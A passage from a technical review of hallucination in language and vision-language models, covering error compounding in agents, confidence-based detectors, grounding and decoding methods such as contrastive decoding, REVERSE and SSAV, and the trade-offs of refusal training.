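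In another case from their study, an agent had to send password notices to two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's chat with an invalid command, so the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed the command had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Commands usually do work, so a learned link between an action and its usual result could explain the mistake. The agent might also have relied on its own plan and paid little attention to the screen. When an action hadn't had the expected effect, GPT-4o made this type of error 38.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20.5%.

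Agents rarely seem to correct themselves by looking again. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced a conflict between text and screenshot at the first step of a longer task, agents recovered on their own in at most 3% of cases. In tool experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that received partial or malformed data repeated the request at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Repeating it would usually have returned the same bad data, so the agents needed to check another source.

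Even a low error rate per step can therefore affect many long tasks. If each of n steps has a probability p of introducing a false observation, and the agent corrects a share r of them, the probability that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

With 20 steps, an assumed error rate of 2% per step and a recovery rate of 3%, about 32% of tasks would contain an uncorrected false observation. If agents caught half of their errors, the figure would be 18%. The calculation treats errors as independent, so it underestimates how many follow the first one, since each false statement in the history can prompt others.

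## Can confidence scores or probes catch these details?

Agents would pass on fewer false observations if software could flag the doubtful ones. Most detectors look for signs of uncertainty when the model produces a detail. This works for guesses, which tend to vary, but a strong association can produce an invented detail with very little uncertainty.

### What the usual detectors measure

Five methods are common:

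- Word probability: how likely the model considered the words it wrote. Perplexity, the usual summary, is exp(−average of log P(word)), so a high value means that the model found its own answer unlikely.
- Entropy: how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates for a word, calculated as −Σ P log P. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability.
- Agreement: how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning.
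- Stated confidence: the model's own rating of its answer, for example from 1 to 5.
- Probes: here, ones that look for signs of a false answer in the model's internal activations.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

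Even for errors in general, the results are mixed. *HalluScan* (2026) sorted 600 answers by a detector's confidence and found hallucinations in 73% of the lowest eighth and still in 36% of the highest. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 detectors and reported AUROCs of up to 0.91 for trained probes, while methods that need no labeled examples stayed near chance. It also warned that some high scores come from differences in how the test prompts are worded, which a detector can learn without measuring the model's uncertainty.

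*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) points out that checking whether a model's answers agree misses "stubborn" errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. An agreement check would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for one person's birthday. But when Zheng and colleagues gave models five prompts for the same photograph, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one answer, so repetition would have made many of them look more reliable.

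### Twenty thousand invented people

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how detectors perform as an association gets stronger. They made up 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise the attribute was random. A higher ρ therefore meant a stronger link between surnames and attributes, like the real link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

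The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of them. For the detection test, they changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data to create new people who were not in that data. They asked where each person was born, and the detectors had to separate the answers about known people from those about the new ones.

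Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but their scores fell as surnames became more informative (higher ρ), and most failed at ρ = 0.9. This held for perplexity, entropy, an attention-based measure, and probes, even though the researchers chose the layer where the probe had worked best in training. The models also gave the surname's usual city more often as ρ rose, so the association was shaping their answers. The same happened when the researchers further trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the made-up people.

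The association can involve the wording of a question instead of the facts. In another version, the researchers linked one attribute to a fixed phrasing. Perplexity detected invented details almost perfectly without this link, but its performance collapsed as the link got stronger.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to say "I don't know", also became less effective. The researchers added training questions about unknown people, with "I don't know" as the answer, then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. This happened at every model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, though even the largest is very small by current standards.

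In one mid-sized model, nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals rather than wrong birthplaces. The model had become worse at distinguishing known people from unknown ones, so it refused some questions it could have answered and answered others it should have refused.

The study counts every answer about an unknown person as a hallucination, because that person doesn't exist. But if someone created a new person by the same rules, with ρ at 0.9, the surname's usual city would be right at least 90% of the time, and a model that was 90% sure of it would be well calibrated. The detectors therefore failed partly because they measure how likely an answer is, while the study tested whether the model had any record of the person. Similarly, high confidence that a diabetic patient takes metformin doesn't show that the doctor's note mentions it.

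### Why a model that generalizes will be confident

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that this problem is hard to avoid. In their setup, data points lie on the surface of a sphere, each labeled +1 or −1. In some regions, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time. Elsewhere, both labels are equally likely, so a model can only memorize each point's label. The model outputs a number, and its distance from zero is the measure of the model's confidence.

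The best prediction for a new point is the average label at its position. This is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 (or −0.98) where the pattern holds and 0 where the labels are random. The theorem covers certain kernel methods, which predict a point's label from its similarity to the training examples. With enough data, such a model that memorizes every example and still generalizes well will have confidence close to 0.98 on new points in the patterned regions. A detector that flags only answers below a lower confidence threshold won't flag any of these points, including the 1% that break the pattern.

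A model could avoid this by treating no two points as similar. It would output zero for everything it had not memorized, so any unfamiliar point would be easy to spot, but it could not apply anything it had learned to a new case. The experiments on knowledge overshadowing pointed to a similar trade-off.

The theorem extends to neural networks only when they are so wide that they behave like kernel methods, so for real language models it is more an analogy than a proof. It also assumes that the model has only the pattern and its memory to go on. A model that summarizes a document or describes a photograph also has evidence about the particular case, which a detector can use.

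### What the Wikipedia test shows about GPT-5

Nobody outside the labs can set ρ for a commercial model. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times each. They then compared the names and terms in the question with those in the model's most common answer:

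overlap = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either

The models rated their answers as more certain, and repeated them more consistently, when the overlap was higher. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, the researchers could also test detectors that need access to the model's internals. These detectors all got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance on the 20% of questions with the highest overlap.

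The evidence for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 is more limited because the researchers ran both remotely and could measure only stated confidence and agreement. Both measures rose with overlap, but they should also do so for correct answers, which usually appear alongside the subject of the question, because a model should be more confident about facts it has encountered often. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 are more convincing because they compare true and false answers at similar levels of overlap, although those groups of questions may also differ in difficulty or subject.

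Overlap also misses strong associations that involve obscure people. If 20 articles mention a person and 10,000 mention an organization, the overlap can't exceed 0.002, even if all 20 also mention the organization.

This affects the study's main example, in which a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the general link between computer scientists and the Association, which has an overlap of 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the Academy. But Adve's name also overlaps more with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the mistake may have come from what the model learned about her specifically.

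Cheang and colleagues measure how much each false answer depends on the name in the question, without using Wikipedia. Existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on Llama-3-8B's errors that depended strongly on the name, and 0.86 to 0.93 on its other errors. After training to decline, the model refused only 33% of the questions behind the strongly name-dependent errors, compared with 82% of those behind the others. These results are probably the best evidence that the pattern in the made-up data also exists in ordinary language models.

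### When does low probability give an invention away?

Invented objects do tend to be words with a low probability, as the captioning study behind LURE found, but the tendency is weak. In *VisER*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested word probability as a detector on captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs, and its average AUROC over four models was 0.63. For MiniGPT-4, which the LURE researchers had studied, it was 0.58. Entropy did slightly worse on average, at 0.60.

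The remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in what the model has in its input. In the first section's invented kitchen example, the photograph lowered the probability of "sink" from 84% to 45% and raised the entropy over the three candidate words from 0.52 to 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10. The model still wrote "sink", but a detector could pick up the higher entropy caused by the conflict between the image and the language prior. When someone asks about a person the model has never encountered, nothing in the input conflicts with the model's associations with the surname.

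So low confidence should be a useful warning when the source clearly disagrees with the association or when the association is weak, but it should fail when the model has only the association to rely on. In the extreme case, where the image is missing, probes could pick out mirage-like answers only about three-quarters of the time. If this explanation is right, blurring a photograph should make its invented objects harder to detect from their probability, but none of these studies tested that.

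The LURE result also averages over every kind of invented object, including those that come from misperception or chance. A model could assign high probability to the invented objects that follow strong associations without changing the average much.

Word probability can also make true details look suspect, because it drops for anything unexpected. If a kitchen really contains a surfboard, the word "surfboard" may get a lower probability than the word "sink" in a kitchen without one. A filter based on probability could therefore remove the details a reader would most want to know about.

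### Looking for support in the image

Another approach is to examine the evidence behind a model's answer instead of its confidence. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each feature in the model's final layers as evidence for or against each possible word. It measures how much the features conflict using a formula from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. For example, if one source gives 0.8 of its support to "sink" and another gives 0.6 to "not a sink", the conflict is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An answer's score is the highest conflict at any of its words.

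They tested this on multiple-choice questions about images, where any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The table compares AUROCs for three models.

| Model | Evidential conflict | Agreement between repeated answers | Log probability, as published | Log probability, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

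Huang and colleagues emphasize that their method beats the others that need only one run of the model. But the AUROC of 0.24 for plain log probability means that this score usually ranks true and false answers the wrong way round, so it is still useful when reversed, with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers probably treated a high log probability as a sign of error, when it should be a sign of confidence. With the direction corrected, plain log probability is clearly better than evidential conflict on two of the three models and about equal on the other.

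Attribution methods divide the credit for a word among parts of the input. Samyoun, Xiao and Du (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models*, use Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each part over every possible order. Suppose a model gives the word "sink" a score of 0 with no input, 3 with the text alone, 1 with the image alone and 3.5 with both. The text adds 3 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second, so its share is 2.75. The image's share is 0.75, so most of the support for "sink" would come from the text.

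The method improved detection accuracy by 8 to 12% over the best alternatives across two image collections and four models. However, attributing a word to the image doesn't prove that the object is there. A photograph of an oven can raise the score for "sink" because the model has learned that the two appear together.

VisER tries to deal with this by combining two scores for each object in a caption. Visual Evidence multiplies how well the object fits the scene by how strongly individual patches of the image point to that specific object. Visual Reliance compares support from the image with support from similar words earlier in the caption:

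Visual Reliance = image support ÷ (image support + text support)

In one example, a model describing a bathroom mentions toothbrushes that aren't there. They fit the scene, but Visual Reliance is low because the earlier words support them more than the image does. In another, a model reports a ski in a picture of someone skateboarding. The person's posture in the image partly supports the ski, but Visual Evidence is low because no part of the picture looks like a ski.

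VisER's average AUROC on MSCOCO was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. On an equal mix of real and invented objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, VisER was right 78.7% of the time. When asked directly about the same objects, the model gave correct yes/no answers 67.8% of the time.

LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 1,510 real objects and 416 invented ones, and VisER's AUROC for this model was 0.86. A rough estimate of how many invented objects it would catch assumes that the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If a user accepts false alarms on 10% of the real objects (151), VisER would catch about 250 of the invented ones and miss about 166. Word probability would catch about 125 at the same false-alarm rate.

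The researchers also tested whether VisER depends on the picture. When they replaced the image with a blank one, VisER's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 0.86 to 0.71. The drop shows that the image matters, but 0.71 is still well above chance, so some of VisER's success must come from something else, perhaps from recognizing objects that models often invent. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the AUROC with a blank image was lower, at 0.62.

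### A limit on the share of false objects

All these methods rank objects by how likely they seem to be invented, but they don't set a cutoff for rejecting them. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Tian and Xie, 2026) proposes CORAL, which aims to keep the false discovery rate (the share of accepted objects that are invented) below a chosen level, such as 10%.

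CORAL adds random noise to the image's features to make one altered version and subtracts the same noise to make another. For each word, it measures how far the logit drops in each version. If the drops are a and b, the word's score is

|a + b| − |a − b|

If a word depends on the image, its logit should drop in both versions. Drops of 2 and 1.5 give a score of 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. If the image doesn't support the word, the noise should push its logit up or down at random. A drop of 0.6 and a rise of 0.5 give a score of 0.1 − 1.1 = −1.

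Unsupported words should then score above and below zero equally often, so CORAL can estimate the errors without knowing what the picture contains. If 20 words score above 1 and two score below −1, about two of the 20, or 10%, are probably false. CORAL picks the lowest cutoff that keeps this estimate within the target.

On POPE's adversarial questions, CORAL lowered the average false discovery rate of three models from 9.7% to 7.6%. The models already met the 10% target without CORAL, so this test provides little evidence about whether the method can enforce it. The share of real objects that the models recognized changed more, rising from 53% to 87%. A filter that only removes objects can't raise that share. On yes/no questions, CORAL may also suppress an unsupported "no", turning it into a "yes", which would make the result hard to apply to captions.

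Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between positive and negative scores is a working assumption. Learned associations are a likely reason for it to fail. If a model has learned to associate the look of a kitchen with sinks, noise that obscures the kitchen will lower the logit for "sink" whether or not the image contains one. An invented sink will then get a high score, just like a real one.

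VisER, evidential conflict and CORAL also need access to a model's logits or internal activations. Users of the leading commercial models usually don't have that access, so they rely on stated confidence and repeated answers, the signals that rose with co-occurrence in GPT-5.

### Removing the cue and asking again

A detector can also look for the association itself. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions with two candidate answers. In its opening example, the question describes a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, over Rod Stewart. Both men were on the label, but the researchers suspect the model links it more strongly to Clapton.

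Their method finds the keyword with the most influence on the model's choice, removes it and runs the question again. The direction of the resulting change is informative, but its size is not, because keywords affected correct answers about as much as wrong ones (0.50 against 0.45 on their scale). Removing the keyword often revealed support for the right answer when the original was wrong, but tended to leave the model without a clear preference when the original was correct.

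This method reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists that the model had the knowledge to answer. The detectors in Cheang and colleagues' study did much worse on associated errors, though the two tests used different questions. The method also needs a second candidate to compare with, which a caption or summary doesn't provide. For a caption, the closest equivalent would be to cover the oven in the image and check whether the sink disappears from the caption.

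Tong and colleagues argue that no single detector suits every error. Measures of uncertainty work best for unstable answers, and removing keywords works best when a misleading cue blocks a correct answer the model could otherwise give. If the model has learned a falsehood, neither method helps much, and the answer has to be checked against an outside source.

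## Which grounding methods reduce the inventions, and what do they cost?

Detectors only flag doubtful details, while grounding methods try to keep them out of the report by making each statement depend more on the image. Some adjust the scores of candidate words while the model writes. Others check the text, either phrase by phrase or once it is finished, as LURE does when it corrects captions. Developers can also train the model further, as with Obliviate, which retrains only the output layer.

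Nearly all of these methods reduce invented objects on some benchmark. But a model can also invent fewer objects by writing less or by answering "no" more often, so the number of real objects it still reports matters just as much.

### Subtracting what the model expects

The best-known method is visual contrastive decoding, from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. At each step, the model runs once with the photograph and once with a copy obscured by random noise. Leng and colleagues found that noise makes models invent more common objects and more of the usual companions of what is in the picture. The noisy run therefore shows roughly what the model expects, and the method subtracts it:

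new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the photograph − α × logit with the noisy copy

The setting α, normally 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. A word's score rises if its logit was higher with the clear photograph than with the noisy copy, and falls if it was lower.

In the first section's invented example, the photograph shows a window and no sink, but "sink" is still the most likely word. With made-up logits for the noisy copy, the method corrects this:

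| Word | Logit, photograph | Logit, noisy copy | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 45% | 14% |
| table | 2 | 2 | 2 | 27% | 23% |
| window | 2 | 1 | 3 | 27% | 63% |

Subtraction can also promote words that make no sense in the sentence. To prevent this, the method excludes any word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the top word's. All three words in the example pass this cut-off.

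The same subtraction can suppress a true object. Suppose another kitchen has a sink and a round lamp that looks a little like a bowl. "Sink" has a logit of 4 with the photograph and 3.8 with the noisy copy, because the model would predict a sink in a kitchen anyway. "Bowl" has logits of 3.5 and 2, because the lamp is visible only in the clear picture. The new logits are 4.2 for "sink" and 5 for "bowl", so the model reports a bowl that isn't there. The method barely raises the logits of true objects that the model would predict anyway, and it raises the logits of misperceived objects because they depend on the image too.

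In general, visual contrastive decoding favors a true object over a false one only if the clear photograph raises the true object's logit more than the false one's. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens by writing 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the objects in MSCOCO photographs. The false options included objects that usually appear with the real ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method favored the true object over the average false one in only 41.6% of the questions. It corrected 62 wrong answers but spoiled 100 right ones, so accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Raising α to 3 lowered accuracy to 63.3%.

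Other ways of making the comparison worked much better. A method called AvisC, which alters the model's internal image features instead of adding noise to the photograph, favored the true object in 98.3% of the questions. It corrected 255 wrong answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. Subtraction can therefore help if the second run captures what should be subtracted, at least when the question lists the candidate objects.

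### Why the early results looked better

Leng and colleagues reported higher accuracy on POPE for all three models they tested. On the adversarial questions about MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 79.0% to 80.9%, but only because it recognized more of the objects that were present, 83% instead of 73%. The published precision and recall imply that it also wrongly answered yes for more of the absent objects, 22% instead of 15%. InstructBLIP improved as intended, with wrong yes answers falling from 27% to 20%.

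Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, explain the shift toward yes. When the picture is noisy, the model mostly answers no, so subtracting the noisy run makes yes more likely. This raises accuracy on questions where the model answers no too often and lowers it elsewhere. To show that accuracy could rise without better use of the image, they tried two crude alternatives with LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the random questions, visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. Adding an instruction to answer yes if possible gave 87.6%, and changing every close decision to yes gave 89.6%.

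The cut-off for unlikely words also improved accuracy. In one example, a model asked about an absent cell phone gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so random sampling would produce the wrong answer about 9% of the time. The cut-off excludes anything below 9.1%, so the model always answers "no", regardless of the subtraction. Leng and colleagues compared their full method with ordinary random sampling, so their comparison attributes the cut-off's effect to the subtraction. On one set of adversarial questions, Yin and colleagues raised LLaVA's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3% with the cut-off alone, while the full method reached 76.4%. The cut-off may also explain part of InstructBLIP's improvement.

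Studies disagree on whether the method increases or reduces invented objects in captions. When Yin and colleagues set the model to always output the most likely word, the method increased the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%. Two later studies, both covered below, tested the method on versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One found a decrease from 48.3% to 45.5%, and the other an increase from 54.2% to 56.6%.

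Yin and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucination at all seems right for the original method but too strong for the whole family, because they did not test AvisC. Chen and colleagues found that, on yes/no questions, AvisC slightly raised the share of present objects recognized (from 74.4% to 76.0%) and slightly lowered the share of absent objects invented (from 8.1% to 7.0%). Simply answering "yes" more often, or "no" more often, cannot produce both improvements.

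### Pasting a fire truck into the picture

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, replace the noise with objects that don't belong. Their method, ACE, pastes two pictures of something unrelated into the background, such as a fire truck in an underwater scene. If the model's predictions hardly change, the researchers take this as a sign that it is following its language prior. The new score is

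new logit = original logit − λ × logit with the pasted objects + 0.4 × logit from stable features

The stable features are the parts of the image representation that the pasted objects did not disturb. The penalty λ depends on how much the two sets of predictions differ, on a scale where 0 means that they are identical:

λ = exp(−100 × difference)

λ is 1 when the predictions are identical and drops to 0.14 when they differ by just 0.02, so the penalty applies almost only where the fire truck did not change the predictions.

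The penalty and the bonus rest on assumptions that partly conflict. The penalty treats a prediction as suspect if it persists with a fire truck in the background, while the bonus treats image features that persist as trustworthy. A clearly visible sink in the foreground should also persist, so the penalty will also apply to real objects, and the bonus has to compensate. The study's results fit this concern, since with the penalty alone, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 80.1% to 81.9%, but its F1 fell, and the researchers describe the model as over-conservative.

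The full method raised accuracy to 84.7% and reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 48.3% to 40.4%. The published scores suggest that it simply makes the model answer "no" more often, though Xiao and colleagues say it doesn't. Accuracy and F1 together imply that wrong "yes" answers fell from about 24% to 4%, but also that the share of present objects the model recognized fell from 84% to 73%. On the popular questions, the same calculation gives a drop in that share from 88% to 82%. The two question sets should cover the same present objects, so the exact figures are doubtful, but both indicate that the model missed more objects.

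ACE takes 2.24 times as long per word as ordinary decoding, and visual contrastive decoding takes 2.34 times as long.

### Backing up and trying again

Adjusting the scores doesn't let the model revise a word it has already written. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, train a model to check its own phrases and rewrite the doubtful ones. Their method, REVERSE, uses 1.3 million training examples in which a marker after each important phrase labels it as supported or unsupported by the image. The researchers made the unsupported phrases by altering correct answers. The training loss skips the words inside those phrases, so the model learns to mark them without learning to write them.

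Suppose the model has written "A kitchen with a stove and a sink". The method then works as follows:

1. It reads off the probability that the next marker is the one for unsupported phrases.
2. If this probability is above 0.003, it goes back to the last supported phrase, "a stove", and continues from there with more randomness in the choice of words.
3. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence. It can also add a hint to the prompt that lists the doubtful phrases.
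4. After 50 attempts in total, it gives up and returns the text with a warning.

The threshold is so low because the model rarely gives the "unsupported" marker much probability, even after an invented object.

REVERSE reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's MSCOCO captions with an invented object from 50.0% to 37.0%. On AMBER, the share fell from 36.4% to 30.4%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 51.0% to 52.2%. This is better evidence of grounding than most methods offer, because the drop did not come from describing less of each image.

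With a stricter threshold of 0.0003, only 10.2% of AMBER captions contained an invention, but the captions mentioned just 26.9% of the real objects, about half as many as before. Mentions of objects that are plausible for the scene but absent fell by an even larger proportion, from 4.2% to 0.9%.

The same trade-off appeared in question answering. On HaloQuest, which includes questions whose answers aren't in the image, the strict setting raised accuracy on those questions from 10.7% to 58.8%. On answerable but visually difficult questions, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 18.7%, because the model stopped attempting questions it would often have got right.

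Wu and colleagues describe the extra computation as manageable, since checking a phrase only requires reading a probability. But the method went back at least once in 63% of the AMBER captions, and the model has to write new text each time.

### Asking a detector four times

*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SSAV, that checks captions with a separate object detector, because a model that checks itself may repeat the mistake it made while writing. The detector's answer can depend on how the request is worded, so SSAV sends it four versions of the request for each object in a caption, such as "sink", "a photo of sink" and "sink in the scene".

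SSAV scores how strongly the best regions match the four requests and whether those regions overlap. It combines the two scores with a geometric mean, which stays low if either score is low. With equal weights, for example, a match score of 0.8 and an overlap score of 0.2 give

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4

An ordinary average would give 0.5. If a request for a sink returns the oven door one time and a shelf the next, the low overlap score can remove "sink" from the caption even though each match looked strong.

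With SSAV, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained an invented object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 13.8% to 8.2%. If SSAV removed no real objects, the second drop means it removed about 44% of the invented ones. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose by 3.2 percentage points, averaged over three photograph collections.

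A detector can give consistent answers to all four requests and still be wrong. It could, for example, mistake the same steel tray for a sink each time. Detectors can also make errors that look like learned association. In ORIC, the detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro reported absent objects much more often when they fit the scene. SSAV should therefore work best against errors that come from the caption model's language prior and match nothing in the picture. It should work less well when the kitchen itself makes the detector report a sink.

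### Training on kitchens without sinks

The methods so far try to counteract the model's link between kitchens and sinks without removing it. A more direct approach is to train the model on scenes that lack the expected object. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*HII-DPO*, 2026) make such pictures by covering an object in a photograph until a detector no longer finds it. They then ask the model for ten descriptions and keep the picture if at least five still mention the covered object. This selects recurring errors, which are more likely to come from association than from random word choice.

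Next, they have the model describe these pictures sentence by sentence. They look for pairs of sentences that follow exactly the same text, where one contains only real objects and the other invents something. The model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) ÷ P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) ÷ P₀(bad))])

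P is the probability of a sentence under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good sentence and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). The text before the two sentences is identical, so the training can focus on the sentence with the invented object.

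Yang and colleagues report that, in the best case, the method reduced hallucination rates on standard benchmarks by 92% compared with the original models. They also report that the models stayed about as good at answering general questions about images.

The main concern is that the model might learn from the covered pictures only that it shouldn't guess what is behind a patch, rather than that a kitchen can lack a sink. Yang and colleagues also built a test from about 800 covered pictures, but it can't show which lesson the model learned. The improvement on ordinary photographs is more informative because they have no patches.

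The method also depends on the detector to identify which sentences are true. If the detector misses a small or unusual object, a correct mention of it counts as an invention during training, so the model could learn to leave out the details that are hardest to predict.

### Can a model unlearn the background?

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, which tries to remove the association explicitly. It sorts training pictures by whether the model should retain or forget what it learned from them. One version would retain pictures of sinks outside kitchens and forget pictures of kitchens without sinks. Another uses the object cut out of its background and the background without the object. A third sorts pictures by whether the model answered correctly.

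The simplest form of the training minimizes

loss = −log P(correct answer, retained pictures) + λ × log P(wrong answer, forgotten pictures)

The first part rewards the model for recognizing real sinks. The second pushes down the probability of reporting a sink because of the kitchen. The trouble is that the logarithm keeps falling without limit as this probability approaches zero, so the training can go on changing the model long after the error has disappeared. A more stable form replaces the second part with

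penalty = (2λ ÷ β) × log[1 + (P ÷ P₀)^β]

where P and P₀ are the probabilities of the wrong answer now and before training. With λ and β both set to 1, the penalty starts at 1.39 and is down to 0.19 once the wrong answer is a tenth as likely as before. After that, there is little left to gain from further changes.

The paper reports fewer inventions and fewer errors caused by backgrounds in LLaVA-1.6-7B and two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Overall performance stayed the same or improved in most tests.

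It also argues that methods such as contrastive decoding only adjust the output and leave the learned association in place. The same objection applies to PURGE to some extent. Its training leaves the image encoder and the original language model unchanged, and adjusts only the part that connects them and some small added components. These changes may suppress the association between "kitchen" and "sink" without erasing it, and further training on other data might bring it back. The training questions also require only yes-or-no answers, so an association could still affect captions.

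Removing the association entirely would also make it harder for the model to recognize a real sink in a blurry picture. Training the model to ignore the background completely doesn't teach it to use the association only when the picture is unclear.

### Putting more weight on some words

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, change how much the model learns from each word of its training captions. They measure a word's dependence on the image by comparing its probability with a clear and a very noisy picture:

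dependence = (P with clear picture − P with noisy picture) ÷ the larger of the two

If a word has a probability of 45% with the clear picture and 84% with the noisy one, its dependence is −0.46. Words below −0.25 are called image-negative, because the picture makes them less likely. Words above 0.25 are image-positive, and the rest are image-invariant.

In several tests, emphasizing the image-positive words, which depend on the picture, made models name more real objects but also invent more. Emphasizing the image-negative words worked better. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and the larger of two training sets, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.0% to 48.8%. The model also found slightly fewer real objects (77.6% instead of 78.7%), and training took 11.2 hours instead of 9.7.

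The researchers explain that most image-negative words are not object names, so the model learns less from the object names around which errors occur. If so, the method makes the model more cautious about naming objects in general and doesn't target their associations.

A control in the same study makes even this uncertain. Removing a random 20% of the training examples, without changing the weights, lowered the share of captions with invented details from 57.0% to 50.4%, which is most of the improvement seen with the new weights. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

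Shen and colleagues also tested an older method that trains the model to stop writing sooner. It more than halved the share of captions with an invented object, from 57.0% to 24.4%, but the captions were 46% shorter and included only 66.9% of the real objects. This is a useful comparison for every other method, because stopping early reduces inventions without changing learned associations such as the one between kitchens and sinks.

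### Learning to say that the image is missing

When the whole image is missing or wrong, the model should decline to answer. To teach this, Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match questions with the right images. They then trained the models on 3,000 questions, each paired separately with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one. The models had to answer when shown the right image and decline otherwise.

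In 15 training runs on ten open models, missing or wrong images led to a mirage 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% of the time afterward. The automatic judge that produced these rates tends to flag too many mirages, but it judged the models both before and after training, so the improvement is probably real. On a test that the models had not trained on, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right images changed by less than one point.

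The examples with altered images were essential, since teaching the models to refuse in general did not have this effect. Black images no longer produced any mirages. The remaining mirages came mostly from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and these are the mistakes a doctor would find hardest to notice.

The training also made the model refuse valid questions. In four training runs of the same model, which differed only in their random starting point, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. If 100 of 10,000 requests arrived with a missing or wrong image, the training could prevent at most 88 mirages, while the model would refuse between about 350 and 2,500 valid questions. This might be acceptable for medical scans, where a refusal means someone has to take a second look and a mirage could lead to the wrong diagnosis, but it would quickly annoy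 people who use the model to describe holiday photographs.

Refusal training also doesn't change what the model has learned to associate with chest X-rays. In the experiments with made-up people, this training became less effective as the link between surnames and birthplaces got stronger. If the same is true of images, it will be least reliable where the learned association is strongest.

### Comparing the gains with the costs

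The table compares results for captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The starting rates differ because the studies used different prompts and training, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Captions with an invented object | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 48.3% → 45.5% | 2.3 times the computing time | Xiao and colleagues |
| ACE | 48.3% → 40.4% | 2.2 times the computing time, probably more missed objects | Xiao and colleagues |
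| REVERSE, normal threshold | 50.0% → 37.0% | Rewriting in 63% of captions on AMBER | Wu and colleagues |
| REVERSE, strict threshold | 50.0% → 13.6% | About half as many real objects mentioned on AMBER | Wu and colleagues |
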